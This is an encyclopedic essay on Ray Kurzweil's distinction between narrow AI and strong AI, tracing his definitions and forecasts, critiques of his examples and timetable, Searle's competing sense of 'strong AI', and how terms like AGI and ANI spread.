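# Ray Kurzweil's distinction between narrow AI and strong AI

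## What Kurzweil means by narrow AI and strong AI

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and technology forecaster, divides artificial intelligence (AI) into two kinds. Narrow AI does one useful job that once required human intelligence, such as reading an electrocardiogram or playing chess. Strong AI has the full range of human intelligence, and Kurzweil argues that a machine with that range will soon surpass it. He drew the distinction in 2002, in a reply to a magazine article, and developed it in the fifth chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He uses "Singularity" to mean a rupture in history, which he expects in the mid-2040s, when people merge with their machines and human intelligence multiplies enormously.

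Kurzweil came to the subject as a builder of pattern-recognition machines. In 1976 he introduced a reading machine for the blind. He told ACM (2016), the computing society, that the hardest part was getting software to recognize any typeface, when existing systems could read only one. Later he sold speech-recognition software. He began forecasting as a business tool. In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil (2001) said that most inventors fail because the market isn't ready, so he started modeling trends to find out what the world would look like by the time he finished a product.

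### The two definitions

*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) defines narrow AI as AI that performs "a useful and specific function that once required human intelligence", and does so "at human levels or better". However well a system performs that function, it remains narrow unless it gains broader abilities. The computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 was therefore narrow AI, and playing better chess would not have changed that. Read literally, the definition also covers a pocket calculator, because arithmetic once required human intelligence, though Kurzweil's own examples (missile guidance, fraud detection, cancer screening) are much more ambitious.

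Strong AI is harder to define because Kurzweil uses the term in two ways. He first defines it as artificial intelligence "that exceeds human intelligence". Shortly afterwards he argues that strong AI "would imply superhuman AI", which would be redundant if strong AI were superhuman by definition, so here he seems to mean AI that matches human intelligence. His predictions also suggest this second meaning. He expects strong AI around 2029, the same year he expects a machine to pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He writes that passing this test is comparable to matching an average, educated person.

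He also gives a more everyday marker, using a cartoon he designed for an earlier book. In it, a man labeled as the human race writes out signs for things only people can do. Discarded signs, including those for chess and face recognition, litter the floor. Kurzweil picks out three of the signs still on the wall as the most difficult, all of them about language: reviewing a movie, holding a press conference and translating speech. He writes that the era of strong AI will have started when people can take those three down.

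The ambiguity matters because it can hide a step. If strong AI means AI that exceeds us, then "strong AI will exceed us" is true by definition and tells nobody anything. If it means AI that matches the full range of human intelligence, the same sentence is a prediction and needs an argument. Kurzweil has an argument, so the second reading is the fairer one. (It also keeps his term apart from that of the philosopher John Searle, for whom "strong AI" is the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind.)

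### From human level to beyond it

Kurzweil bases his case that machines will go beyond human-level intelligence on things that ordinary computers already do better than people. His case doesn't depend, at least at first, on machines redesigning themselves.

The most important of these advantages is that machines can copy what they have learned. One of Kurzweil's companies spent years training a single research computer to recognize continuous speech, playing it thousands of hours of recordings and correcting its errors. Customers could then load the finished patterns onto their own computers in seconds, whereas a person who knows French can't transfer that knowledge to someone else this way. Machines can also pool their memory and processing power far more easily than people can, and they can recall billions of facts exactly. They always perform at their peak, and they can combine the best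 skills of different people. One person may have mastered musical composition and another transistor design, but no one has the time or mental capacity to master every field. Kurzweil notes that a "human level" of composing could mean Beethoven's level or the average person's. He expects machines to match composers like Beethoven and then surpass them.

Kurzweil argues that computers and people have different strengths, and that once computers acquire the human ones, they will have both sets while people still have only their own.

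Kurzweil assumes that a machine with human-level intelligence would keep the existing strengths of computers, such as fast arithmetic, exact recall and effortless copying. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, speculated that a machine with real intelligence might be bad at fast, accurate arithmetic because the concepts that the numbers called up would distract it. Kurzweil mentions this idea in the postscript to *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) and calls it dubious, but doesn't explain why. Such a machine could still use a calculator, as people do, and would have easier access to it. It is less obvious that exact recall or effortless copying would survive in every design that thinks as flexibly as a person.

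If the assumption holds, the shifting definition makes more sense. Computers would reach human ability one skill at a time, and by the time they matched people at the last and hardest skill, they would be far ahead at most of the others, so no machine would ever be merely equal to people. Kurzweil wrote in the same postscript that "no bell will ring when it happens". The two meanings of strong AI would then describe nearly the same machines, and his parenthesis states the conclusion of this argument as if it were part of the definition.

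### The shopping mall and the engineers

An AI that is better than a person is still a long way from the Singularity. The usual explanation of how one leads to the other is runaway AI, in which a strong AI is copied many times, the copies study and improve their own design, and the improved versions do the same again, faster each time. Kurzweil accepts this logic but disagrees about when the process begins.

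Kurzweil points out that human-level intelligence has limits, and that the world already had about six billion examples of it in 2005. If a hundred reasonably well-educated people from a shopping mall were asked to improve human intelligence, they wouldn't get very far, even with a template of it. They would probably struggle to make a simple computer, and thinking faster or having larger memories wouldn't immediately solve the problem. But a hundred scientists and engineers with the right backgrounds could improve a design if they had access to it. A machine equivalent to a hundred such people, then a thousand, then a million, each working much faster than a biological human, would eventually bring on a rapid acceleration.

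Kurzweil considers a machine that has just passed the Turing test to be only about as capable as an ordinary person, so he places the Singularity well after strong AI. He expects strong AI around 2029, a period of "consolidation" through the 2030s while machines pick up skills and absorb what people know, and the Singularity in the mid-2040s.

The example is useful because it distinguishes matching a typical person from being able to do AI research. But it doesn't explain a gap of some fifteen years. Elsewhere in the chapter, Kurzweil expects machines to compress the twenty years of a basic human education into weeks or less, and only one machine has to learn a skill before all of them can have it. At that rate, the shoppers would be engineers within months. One could reply that a hundred extra engineers make little difference to a world that has millions, and that the machines would need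 years to reach a million. That reply depends on the quantity of hardware, which is already the basis for the later date.

Kurzweil estimates that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, that is a billion times as much, or 10²⁶ calculations per second. He estimates the same total for the whole human race, assuming ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each. By the mid-2040s he expects a thousand dollars alone to buy 10²⁶, so one year's spending will buy 10³⁵, a billion times the human total. He sets the Singularity at 2045 for that reason.

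AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, finds that this reasoning combines an extrapolation from hardware with "a guess for how much machine computation is needed" to disrupt society on a large scale. The date depends heavily on that guess, and the arithmetic gives no reason to choose a billion times the human total over a smaller multiple. Kurzweil's figures imply a tenfold gain roughly every year and a half, so if a thousand times the human total were enough, the date would fall in the later 2030s.

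### Turing's test and Feigenbaum's

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 and confined it to written language. Kurzweil sees that restriction as Turing's insight. He thinks no simple trick will let a program converse like a human, even by text, so a machine that manages it must have the flexibility of human intelligence. He doesn't claim much practical value for the test and is more interested in what engineers can do after a machine passes it. He writes that aviation came from amplifying a subtle property of air flowing over a curved surface, and he expects engineers to amplify intelligence in the same way once they have captured it.

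Kurzweil has long known that the Turing test is a blurry threshold. *Passing the Turing Test*, a section of the 1990 book, imagines two news reports of a program's success. In one, scientists celebrate, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a persistent critic of AI, admits that he was wrong. In the other, which Kurzweil thought much more likely, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky complains that the judge didn't know the field and had too little time, and Dreyfus dismisses the result as hype and asks to be the judge himself. Kurzweil conceded that the technology of 1990 was already close to passing if the judges were naive enough and the conversations short. His claim that no trick will do therefore holds only for a demanding version of the test, and Turing never fixed the rules. When Kurzweil bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor in 2002, they took months to agree on some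 rules. By 2005 he was predicting a run of premature claims, which informed observers, "probably including myself", would debunk. He expected a broad consensus only long after a machine had actually passed.

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist, proposed a variant of the Turing test that looks harder. It pits a computer against an elite practitioner in each of three fields of science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. The judge in each round is a member of the US National Academy who works in that field. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one would with a colleague, and then has to identify the human more reliably than by chance.

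Kurzweil suggests that Feigenbaum's test may matter more than Turing's, since a machine that passes it would have the technical skill to improve its own design. Early AI systems proved theorems and diagnosed infections long before any could chat like a child, but they lacked the flexible command of language that both tests require. So he expects machines to pass Feigenbaum's test in some disciplines at around the same time as Turing's, and in all disciplines some time after that.

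This fits poorly with his timetable. To improve itself, a machine needs to be good at computer science, but it doesn't need to pass as a molecular biologist. If computer science is among the early disciplines, machines capable of improving themselves would arrive in about 2029, along with those that can pass as shoppers. Kurzweil doesn't say which disciplines he expects machines to master first.

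### The distinction before it had a name

Kurzweil drew the distinction in the 1990 postscript, well before he adopted the terms "narrow AI" and "strong AI". He writes there that computers rival human experts "within narrow domains", and he contrasts this with "the full range of human intelligence". He needs this contrast to answer whether machines think. The computers of 1990 were already thinking if intelligent performance in specific areas is enough, but no machine had begun to think if thinking takes an overall ability comparable to a person's.

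In the section on the Turing test, Kurzweil divides the same idea into four levels. At level 1, different programs arguably pass narrow versions of the test, in areas such as diagnosing illnesses or composing music. At level 2, their ability is well established and people rely on them. At level 3, a single system arguably passes the full test, amid controversy, and at level 4 no reasonable person who knows the field disputes that computers can pass it. Kurzweil put 1990 at level 1 and expected level 2 around the end of the century. His later distinction between narrow and strong AI corresponds to the change from many specialized programs at level 2 to a single system at level 3.

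In 1991 he told the trade paper *Computerworld* that AI systems could emulate human intelligence "within a narrow domain" but "become idiots again when they go outside their area of expertise". TechRadar's *What will people do in the year 2050* quotes the interview at length. Again he described the idea without using the terms "narrow AI" and "strong AI". He also described overcoming this limit by combining systems for speech recognition, language understanding and expert decisions, so that together they could handle a wider range of tasks than each could alone.

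Kurzweil's argument about going beyond human level was more cautious in the interview than it later became. He said that a computer equal to people in some areas would necessarily be greatly superior in others, which is close to describing any computer. Eight years later, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he made a claim about intelligence as a whole, writing that a computer with a human level of intelligence "will necessarily roar past it". The prologue containing that claim uses the phrase "intelligent yet narrow domains", but still not the terms "narrow AI" or "strong AI". Both terms appear in the 2002 reply, and by 2005 he was organizing a whole chapter around them.

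Kurzweil's predicted date became firmer along with his claim. In 1990 he placed level 4 between 2020 and 2070 and added that his prediction might be no more accurate than Turing's, which had been for 2000. In the 2001 talk he recalled the range as 2020 to 2050 and said his view had basically not changed. The publisher of his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, traces the 2029 prediction to the books of 1999 and 2005. In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, O'Keefe (2013) asked him how long it would take to build a working artificial brain, and he replied, "I've consistently said 2029." That is fair for the books from 1999 on, but not for his 1990 prediction.

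## The claim that narrow AI runs the economy unnoticed

Kurzweil uses the idea of narrow AI to answer people who think that artificial intelligence failed. In the early 1980s, large companies spent billions of dollars on AI after hearing promises of thinking machines within ten years. The results disappointed them, and funding and interest collapsed in what became known as the AI winter. In 2005 Kurzweil was still meeting people who thought AI had ended with it. He compares this to believing that the internet died in the dot-com crash, or to standing in a rain forest and asking where all the species are when hundreds live a short walk away.

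Kurzweil writes that AI kept spreading after the bust, until thousands of applications were in use in every industry. Most of them had been research projects ten to fifteen years earlier. If they all stopped at once, he writes, the economy would "grind to a halt". Banks would close, and most transportation and communications would fail. He adds that this wasn't true a decade before.

Part of Kurzweil's evidence comes from researching his own books. In the late 1980s he had to search libraries and visit laboratories on three continents to find a few working examples for his first book on AI. For his 2005 book he found thousands. But he also mentions that the internet wasn't yet widespread during the earlier search, so some of the difference must be because it had become easier to look things up.

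### The 2005 examples

Kurzweil lists several dozen systems, and many of his most impressive figures come from people with an interest in them. He writes that a program called FocalPoint analyzes about 10% of the Pap smears (slides used to screen for cervical cancer) in the United States, citing *Wired* magazine and quoting an employee of the program's maker, TriPath Imaging. *Wired* is also his source on Ascent Technology's airport scheduler, which assigns gates, equipment and staff. He credits the scheduler with raising productivity by about 30% and quotes only Ascent's founder on it. The drug company Abbott said that six researchers in an automated laboratory matched two hundred in its older ones. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency and a major funder of AI, said that AI planning systems, including those used in the 1991 Gulf War, had saved more than the government had spent on AI research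 in several decades.

Kurzweil writes that by the end of 2003, the NASDAQ stock exchange's monitoring program, SONAR, had detected more than 180 incidents that were referred to the authorities. But his note cites a press release that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence issued on July 30, 2003, five months before the year ended. Either the release contained a forecast or Kurzweil has the date or the source wrong. He also doesn't say how many of the incidents turned out to be fraud.

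The companies may well have been right about their own products. One of the better-sourced examples is a "robot scientist" at the University of Wales, which devised and ran its own experiments on yeast. Its developers reported in *Nature* that its discoveries were comparable to those of human scientists and its experiments cost about a third as much. But this was a laboratory system, as were several others on the list, and the economy did not depend on it. The examples relevant to Kurzweil's claim are systems that companies were already using, such as those for fraud detection, airport scheduling and inventory forecasting.

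### The blood test for ovarian cancer

The most striking number in the list is for a blood test for ovarian cancer that was not yet in use. Emanuel Petricoin, who helped run a joint research program of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Cancer Institute, had led its development. Kurzweil quotes him calling the test "an astonishing 100% accurate", even for early tumors.

The test used a laser and a detector to measure the proteins in a blood sample, producing 15,154 readings. A genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly combines candidate solutions and keeps the best, then searched for a handful of readings that separated women with cancer from women without it. The researchers trained the program on half of the samples from each group and tested it on the rest. It identified all 50 cancers and cleared 47 of the 50 healthy women. The 100% figure therefore referred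 only to the cancers, and 6% of the healthy women received false alarms. If one woman in 2,500 has the disease, roughly the rate after menopause, a screening test with that error rate would give false alarms to about 150 healthy women for every cancer it found.

Even those results may have had little to do with cancer. Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004), in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*, reanalyzed three data sets that Petricoin's group had posted online. The readings that separated the two groups of women in the second set did not separate them in the third. In one set, Baggerly's team could tell cancer samples from healthy ones using parts of the data that should have contained only noise, most likely because the laboratory had handled the two groups of samples differently.

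Kurzweil describes this kind of failure elsewhere in the same chapter. A researcher used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, but the winning circuit was a radio that picked up the hum of a nearby computer and worked only at one spot on the table. The cancer program likewise scored points for telling two sets of samples apart, and it could use any difference between them to do so.

Petricoin's group objected that it had mixed the cancer and healthy samples at random, which should have ruled out such an error. Baggerly, Coombes and Morris replied in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data* (2007) that by December 2004 the group's website described the samples in the third set as "not randomized". They also answered a separate study that seemed to vindicate the method, in which 18 readings chosen from the second set had separated the third set perfectly. Eighteen readings picked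 at random did almost as well, and 13 of the original 18 had switched direction, so levels that were high in cancer patients in one set were high in healthy women in the other. The same team had concluded in *Signal in noise* (2005) that the method did no better than chance on the later data. They blamed the design of the experiments and thought the underlying technology might still prove useful.

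The first reanalysis appeared online in January 2004, well before Kurzweil's book came out, but his passage on the test doesn't mention it.

Correlogic Systems, the company that wrote the program, had meanwhile developed a commercial test called OvaCheck. According to The Gray Sheet's *Correlogic's OvaCheck*, it had planned as early as 2003 to offer the test across the United States through two large laboratory companies. The FDA ruled in its *Letter to Correlogic Systems, Inc* (2004) that the software was a medical device and needed approval first, and Correlogic pulled back from the plan. The National Cancer Institute's *The NCI/FDA Proteomics Research Program, Its Research, and Diagnostic Tests* (2005) distinguishes the original work, which it describes as a feasibility study, from OvaCheck, which used different instruments and methods. The reanalysis therefore doesn't settle whether OvaCheck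 worked.

A version of OvaCheck that measured eight proteins did get a CE mark, which allows a product to be sold in Europe. Correlogic filed for bankruptcy in July 2010. Vermillion, another diagnostics company, agreed to buy Correlogic's whole ovarian cancer business for $435,000 (*Asset Purchase Agreement*, 2011). BioCentury's *Correlogic, Vermillion deal* still describes the tests as "development-stage".

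The failure of one experimental test barely weakens a claim about systems already in use. But it shows why a developer's accuracy figure is weak evidence that a program works "at human levels or better", as Kurzweil's definition of narrow AI requires.

### Why people stop calling it AI

The tendency to stop calling a technique AI once it works is known as the AI effect, and others described it long before Kurzweil. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler was saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Hofstadter published a version of the remark in 1979 as "Tesler's Theorem". Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, published the same year, described a chorus of critics who responded to each success by saying that it wasn't thinking.

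One reason Kurzweil gives for narrow AI going unnoticed is that a technique that works tends to become a field of its own, as happened with speech recognition, machine vision and data mining. Only the unsolved problems are still called AI, which makes AI look like a failure.

Kurzweil also thinks a method stops seeming intelligent once someone explains it. He quotes Rodney Brooks, then director of MIT's AI laboratory, who complained that each piece of AI "stops being magical" when researchers figure it out. Kurzweil compares this to Dr. Watson, who is impressed by Sherlock Holmes's deductions until he hears how Holmes made them.

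In the same passage Kurzweil quotes the computer scientist Elaine Rich, who defines AI as the study of making computers do things at which, "at the moment, people are better". Her definition fits badly with his own, under which a program is narrow AI only if it performs at human level or better. By Rich's definition, a problem would no longer belong to AI once a program reached that level, so people would be right to stop calling the program AI.

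In his 2002 reply to an article in the business magazine *Red Herring*, Kurzweil gave a simpler reason, which is that "AI" is too broad a label to be informative. A bank that buys software to catch stolen credit cards will call it fraud detection because of what it does, while the engineers may call it a neural network because of how it works. Both names are more informative than "AI", so people can prefer them without being biased against machines.

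After the AI winter, companies selling software in the 1990s also had little to gain commercially from telling customers that their products used AI. Kurzweil's notes quote a *Computerworld* article on how inflated expectations had tarnished AI's image.

Only the psychological explanation implies that people misjudge what the machines can do. If the label was merely uninformative or bad for sales, the bank knew what its software did and called it something else, so "unnoticed" would be too strong a word.

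### Whether a calculator counts

A more serious problem is that Kurzweil's definition may make his claim too easy to defend. If the definition covers pocket calculators, it also covers payroll programs and telephone exchanges. Saying that the economy would stop without AI then amounts to saying that it would stop without computers, which hardly anyone would dispute.

Kurzweil could accept that a calculator is narrow AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom he quotes at length, recalls that early computers were called "giant brains" because they could do sums. Moravec thinks this is hard to appreciate now, partly because computers turned out to be so stupid at everything else. Counting calculators as narrow AI is consistent, but it makes the claim about the economy true at the expense of making it uninteresting.

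A better reply would limit narrow AI to the kinds of technique Kurzweil describes in the chapter, such as learning from examples, weighing uncertain evidence and searching through huge numbers of possibilities. This excludes calculators but still includes software that reads Pap smears or detects fraud. Under this definition, though, the claim about the economy needs evidence. A bank whose fraud detection failed in 2005 could still have taken deposits and cleared checks, though it would have lost more money to thieves. An airport could have gone back to assigning gates by hand. Kurzweil himself says the economy could have managed without AI in the mid-1990s.

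Kurzweil could answer that losing the software overnight would be much harder than never having had it, since by 2005 companies had let go of the staff and forgotten the procedures it replaced. That is plausible, but he doesn't describe any actual breakdown that would show how much damage the loss would do. The only market-wide figure he gives is a forecast by a research firm, Business Communications Company, that sales of AI applications would reach $21 billion in 2007 after growing by 12.2% a year from 2002. This implies sales of about $12 billion in 2002, far less than a thousandth of the world economy. Software can be indispensable even if companies spend little on it, so the figure doesn't refute his claim, but it doesn't support it either.

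His examples support the more modest claim that by 2005 AI techniques were doing routine work in many industries, which is enough to answer anyone who thought the field had died in the 1980s.

### What the chess computer proved

When people stop counting a skill as intelligent once a machine has it, Kurzweil tends to treat them as moving the standard. But in the case of chess, they may have learned something about the game. Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after IBM's computer Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, Hofstadter said he now realized that chess didn't require thought.

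Kurzweil's own description of chess programs gives Hofstadter some support. People rely on recognizing patterns, while the machine works through millions of possible moves and replies. Kurzweil estimates that looking one move further ahead takes about five times as much computing, so looking ten moves further would take about ten million times as much. Engineers can achieve this with faster hardware and by discarding hopeless lines early, but none of this would help the machine review a movie.

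Kurzweil can grant that chess doesn't need general intelligence, because his definition requires only that it once took human intelligence, and for centuries only humans could play it well. He could also point out that critics can conclude the same about every other skill. If translation and driving don't need general intelligence either, it becomes hard to say what does. A critic who wants to avoid this problem should name in advance a task that would require general intelligence. Hofstadter did so with chess, which allowed his claim to be tested and shown wrong.

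### When AI became a selling point

Kurzweil had complained that working AI went by other names, but by the mid-2020s companies were advertising AI, and some claimed to use it when they didn't. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the US Securities and Exchange Commission a total of $400,000 over false statements about their use of AI. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. He had told investors that AI completed the app's purchases, but prosecutors alleged that contract workers in the Philippines completed them by hand.

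The label's commercial value explains this better than people's understanding of the technology does. The term "AI" was no more precise in 2024 than in 2002, but by 2024 it attracted investors.

Many people still overlook the older, less visible uses of AI. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center asked about 11,000 American adults to identify the use of AI in six everyday settings, and only 30% got all six right. About two-thirds recognized it in fitness trackers, but only half recognized it in email spam filters, which were among Kurzweil's examples in 2005. Gallup found in late 2024 that 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features in the previous week, and that nearly two-thirds didn't realize it.

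The results of surveys like these depend on what the pollster counts as AI. Gallup's list included weather apps, whose forecasts in 2024 still came mostly from conventional simulations of the atmosphere. Someone who checked the forecast and said they hadn't used AI may have had a narrower, and perhaps better, definition than Gallup's.

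## How the terms spread and what competes with them

"Strong AI" already had a meaning when Kurzweil took it up. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used it for the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that the program explains how people understand them. He contrasted this with "weak" or "cautious" AI, the view that a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test their theories precisely. Searle did not object to weak AI and wrote the paper to argue against strong AI.

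His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. If a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, people can tell that he didn't eat it, even though the story never says so. The program could make such inferences too, using stored information about restaurants.

Searle's reply was the thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. He imagines himself locked in a room, matching Chinese symbols by their shapes according to rules written in English. With good enough rules, his answers to questions in Chinese would be as good as a native speaker's, but he wouldn't understand a word of them. He would answer questions in English equally well, and he would understand those. Searle concludes that two systems could both pass the Turing test even if only one of them understands anything.

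### Strong in one sense but not the other

If a machine could review movies, hold press conferences, translate speech and pass the most demanding version of the Turing test, Kurzweil would call it strong AI. If Searle is right, the machine could do all this by running a program and understand nothing, so the claim he calls strong AI would still be false.

A program could also vindicate strong AI in Searle's sense while falling far short of it in Kurzweil's. Schank's program, which could handle only simple stories of a familiar kind, would have done this if it had literally understood them, as its admirers claimed.

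Kurzweil answers Searle in chapter 9 of his 2005 book. He thinks the Chinese room contradicts itself, because a system that didn't understand Chinese couldn't answer every unexpected question in it, and a competent questioner would soon expose it. The man in the room is only one small part of the system, and Kurzweil points out that none of his own neurons understands English either. Searle had considered a similar reply in 1980. He suggested that the man could memorize all the rules and do the work in his head, so that he contained the whole system, and still not know what the symbols meant.

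If Kurzweil is right, the two senses of "strong AI" are closer together, since any machine with the full range of human intelligence would also understand what it was talking about. They would still differ, because many people now use "strong AI" to mean a conscious machine. Kurzweil says that the Chinese room doesn't show whether a copy of the brain would be conscious, and that no objective measurement could settle the question. A machine could therefore be strong AI in his sense while its consciousness remained an open question.

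The chapter itself shows how the senses get mixed up. Kurzweil first defends "strong AI" against critics who think machines will never match the full range of human intelligence. A few pages later he quotes Searle's "argument against strong AI" without mentioning that Searle means something else by the term. A reader could easily think Searle had set a limit on what machines can do, when Searle assumes from the start, for the sake of argument, that they perform perfectly.

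### Where "AGI" came from

In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love the term but preferred it to the alternatives.

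A few years later, someone told Goertzel that Mark Gubrud, a Maryland researcher, had used the same phrase before him, in a 1997 article about future technologies and their risks. But the term spread through Goertzel, who had got it from Legg. Goertzel asks readers to tell him of any use before Gubrud's.

Goertzel objected to Kurzweil's wording. The natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", and he thought it insulting to call existing systems weak when one of them, Deep Blue, was "a rather strong chess player". Kurzweil had avoided this by pairing "strong" with "narrow", which Goertzel also found unsatisfactory. He doesn't explain why, but the two words aren't opposites, and a system can be both, as Deep Blue was.

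Goertzel's other complaint was that Searle had already used "strong AI" to mean something else. But Goertzel summarizes Searle loosely, describing strong AI as the hypothesis that we should credit a system with a mind if it behaves as though it has one. That is closer to Turing's position. Searle's thesis is about the program, and behavior comes into it mainly because his opponents offered it as evidence of understanding.

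Another candidate was "human-level AI", which researchers were already using as a name for conferences. According to Proulx's (2007) summary of one of his journal articles, Goertzel rejected that term too, because humans may not have the smartest possible minds and because it is hard to say what counts as the human level. Kurzweil had noticed the second problem when he wrote about composing music.

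Goertzel is fairly frank about his term's weaknesses. No real system is totally general, and intelligence has many definitions, of which Legg helped collect more than seventy. In a 2007 talk, Goertzel gave what he admitted was "kind of a fuzzy definition", placing AGI somewhere between a chess program and a theoretical machine that could solve anything given unlimited computing power. He said an AGI should be able to watch a game and work out the rules, or arrive in a new country and learn the language and customs.

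Kurzweil asks how a machine compares with people across the range of things people do, while Goertzel cares most about whether it can work out for itself what to do in an unfamiliar situation. A machine that learned every new game by watching, but played them all badly, would have some of what Goertzel wanted and still be far from strong AI.

### How "narrow AI" spread

In the same talk, Goertzel (2007) said he believed he had picked up the term "narrow AI" from one of Kurzweil's books. The now-familiar contrast between narrow AI and AGI, at least as Goertzel used it, therefore probably owes its first term to Kurzweil. Goertzel adopted "AGI" because he disliked Kurzweil's term "strong AI".

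The clearest evidence of Kurzweil's influence on the term is this one man's hedged recollection, which doesn't show that Kurzweil coined it. The words and the idea behind the term were in use well before 2002. Kurzweil had come close to it in the 1991 interview that TechRadar quotes, and anyone who described the specialized programs of that period as working in narrow domains could have independently shortened the phrase to "narrow AI".

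The terms reached a much larger audience in 2015 through the blogger Tim Urban. His essay *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015) described three levels of AI, which he called artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence (ASI). A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *The AI Revolution*, reported that the first part of his essay had 22,000 shares on social media when the second came out. To illustrate narrow AI, Urban told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that the music service Pandora can recommend songs, but that if you ask it for dating advice "it will look at you blankly".

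In *Where We Are Currently*, the section of his essay on existing systems, Urban defines ANI as machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence or efficiency "at a specific thing". This is very close to Kurzweil's definition, which also requires the machine to be at least as good as a person. Urban's examples include computers that tune "the parameters of the fuel injection systems" in cars and software that picks the gate for an arriving plane. Kurzweil's chapter quotes Rodney Brooks giving both examples, the first in almost the same words.

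That is too close to be a coincidence, but it doesn't show where Urban got the term. He could have found the Brooks quotation somewhere else, and Brooks was talking about plain "A.I." There is much stronger evidence that Urban borrowed the examples than that he borrowed the name.

One clear advantage of Urban's scheme over Kurzweil's is that it has separate names for machines that match human intelligence and machines that exceed it.

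*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 report from the White House's National Science and Technology Council, contrasts "Narrow AI", which addresses specific areas such as strategy games and image recognition, with "General AI", a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". It doesn't credit Kurzweil where it introduces the terms. The wording may resemble his because it derives indirectly from his work, or just because it is the obvious way to describe the difference.

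The council also dropped Kurzweil's requirement that narrow AI work at human level or better, and required only that it address a particular kind of problem. Its examples include language translation, which a footnote describes as having only recently become usable and "by no means fully fluent". Machine translation in 2016 therefore met the White House definition of narrow AI, but not Kurzweil's on a strict reading.

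Translation also moved from strong AI to narrow AI. In 2005 Kurzweil expected that speech translation would have to wait for strong AI. Ten years later Urban called Google Translate a "classic ANI" and described apps that combined it with voice recognition to translate speech. Urban classified it this way because it did one job, whereas Kurzweil had assumed that doing that job properly would take a whole mind. Both could be right about different standards of translation, since producing a serviceable version of a sentence is much easier than interpreting for a diplomat.

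Current reference works treat "weak AI" and "narrow AI" as near-synonyms, which loses Searle's distinction. Searle used "weak AI" for the view that computers are tools for studying the mind, and someone could take that view of a machine with every human ability.

### What Kurzweil says now

Kurzweil has largely adopted the newer vocabulary. In the opening pages of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he writes of "human-level intelligence" and "superhuman AI", and describes GPT-4 and Gemini as encouraging steps toward "general intelligence". He also says he dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes the intelligence sound unreal. Goertzel dislikes it too, but because he worries that it makes intelligent machines sound like tools.

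In interviews Kurzweil says "AGI", even when he is describing the past. He told Science Friday that in 1999 he predicted both the Turing test and AGI by 2029. On a page of updates titled *Ray Kurzweil*, he recalls a conference at Stanford in 2000 where about 80% of the experts agreed that "we would reach AGI" but thought it would take a hundred years. At the time, Legg hadn't yet suggested the name to Goertzel. Kurzweil is restating an old prediction in new words, which is harmless as long as they mean the same thing as the old ones.

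In June 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted in *The Great AI Retrenchment has begun* that Kurzweil had mentioned 2032 in an interview with *Wired*. Marcus took this to mean that Kurzweil's forecast for AGI had slipped by three years, from 2029. He also thought Kurzweil had replaced general intelligence with the ability to write first-rate poetry as his target. Kurzweil emailed him a correction. Marcus (2024) reports in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* that Kurzweil still defined AGI as AI that can perform "any cognitive task an educated human can", and still expected it by 2029. Kurzweil said that matching the best poets was a higher bar and might take longer. Marcus corrected his essay but still predicted that AGI won't arrive by 2029.

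Kurzweil gave *The Guardian* a tougher definition of AGI than the one in the email. ZME Science quotes him telling the newspaper that AGI can do everything any human can do, "but to a superior level". An educated human can write a passable poem and follow an argument about physics, but "any human" includes the best living poet and physicist. In the same interview, Kurzweil allowed for a few years after 2029 in which AI would still trail the top people at a few things, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays. That makes the two statements easier to reconcile as a forecast, but it leaves AGI with the same ambiguity as "strong AI", because a machine could meet one definition years before the other.

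### Breadth and skill as separate scales

In Kurzweil's pair of terms, "narrow" describes how many things a system can do, but "strong" sounds like a description of how well it does them. These can vary independently, so a single scale from narrow to strong has no clear place for a system like Deep Blue, which played chess very well but could do nothing else.

Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and other colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this into a grid in *Levels of AGI* (2023). One column is for narrow systems, which handle a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and the other is for general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The rows are levels of performance. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the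 90th, and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

Morris and colleagues put Deep Blue in the narrow column at virtuoso level. They put ChatGPT, as it was in 2023, in the general column at the emerging level, three rows lower. Deep Blue was far better at its one job than ChatGPT was at most of its many jobs, yet ChatGPT was the one that counted as an early form of AGI. (They put calculator software in the bottom row, "No AI", which disposes of the calculator that Kurzweil's definition lets in.)

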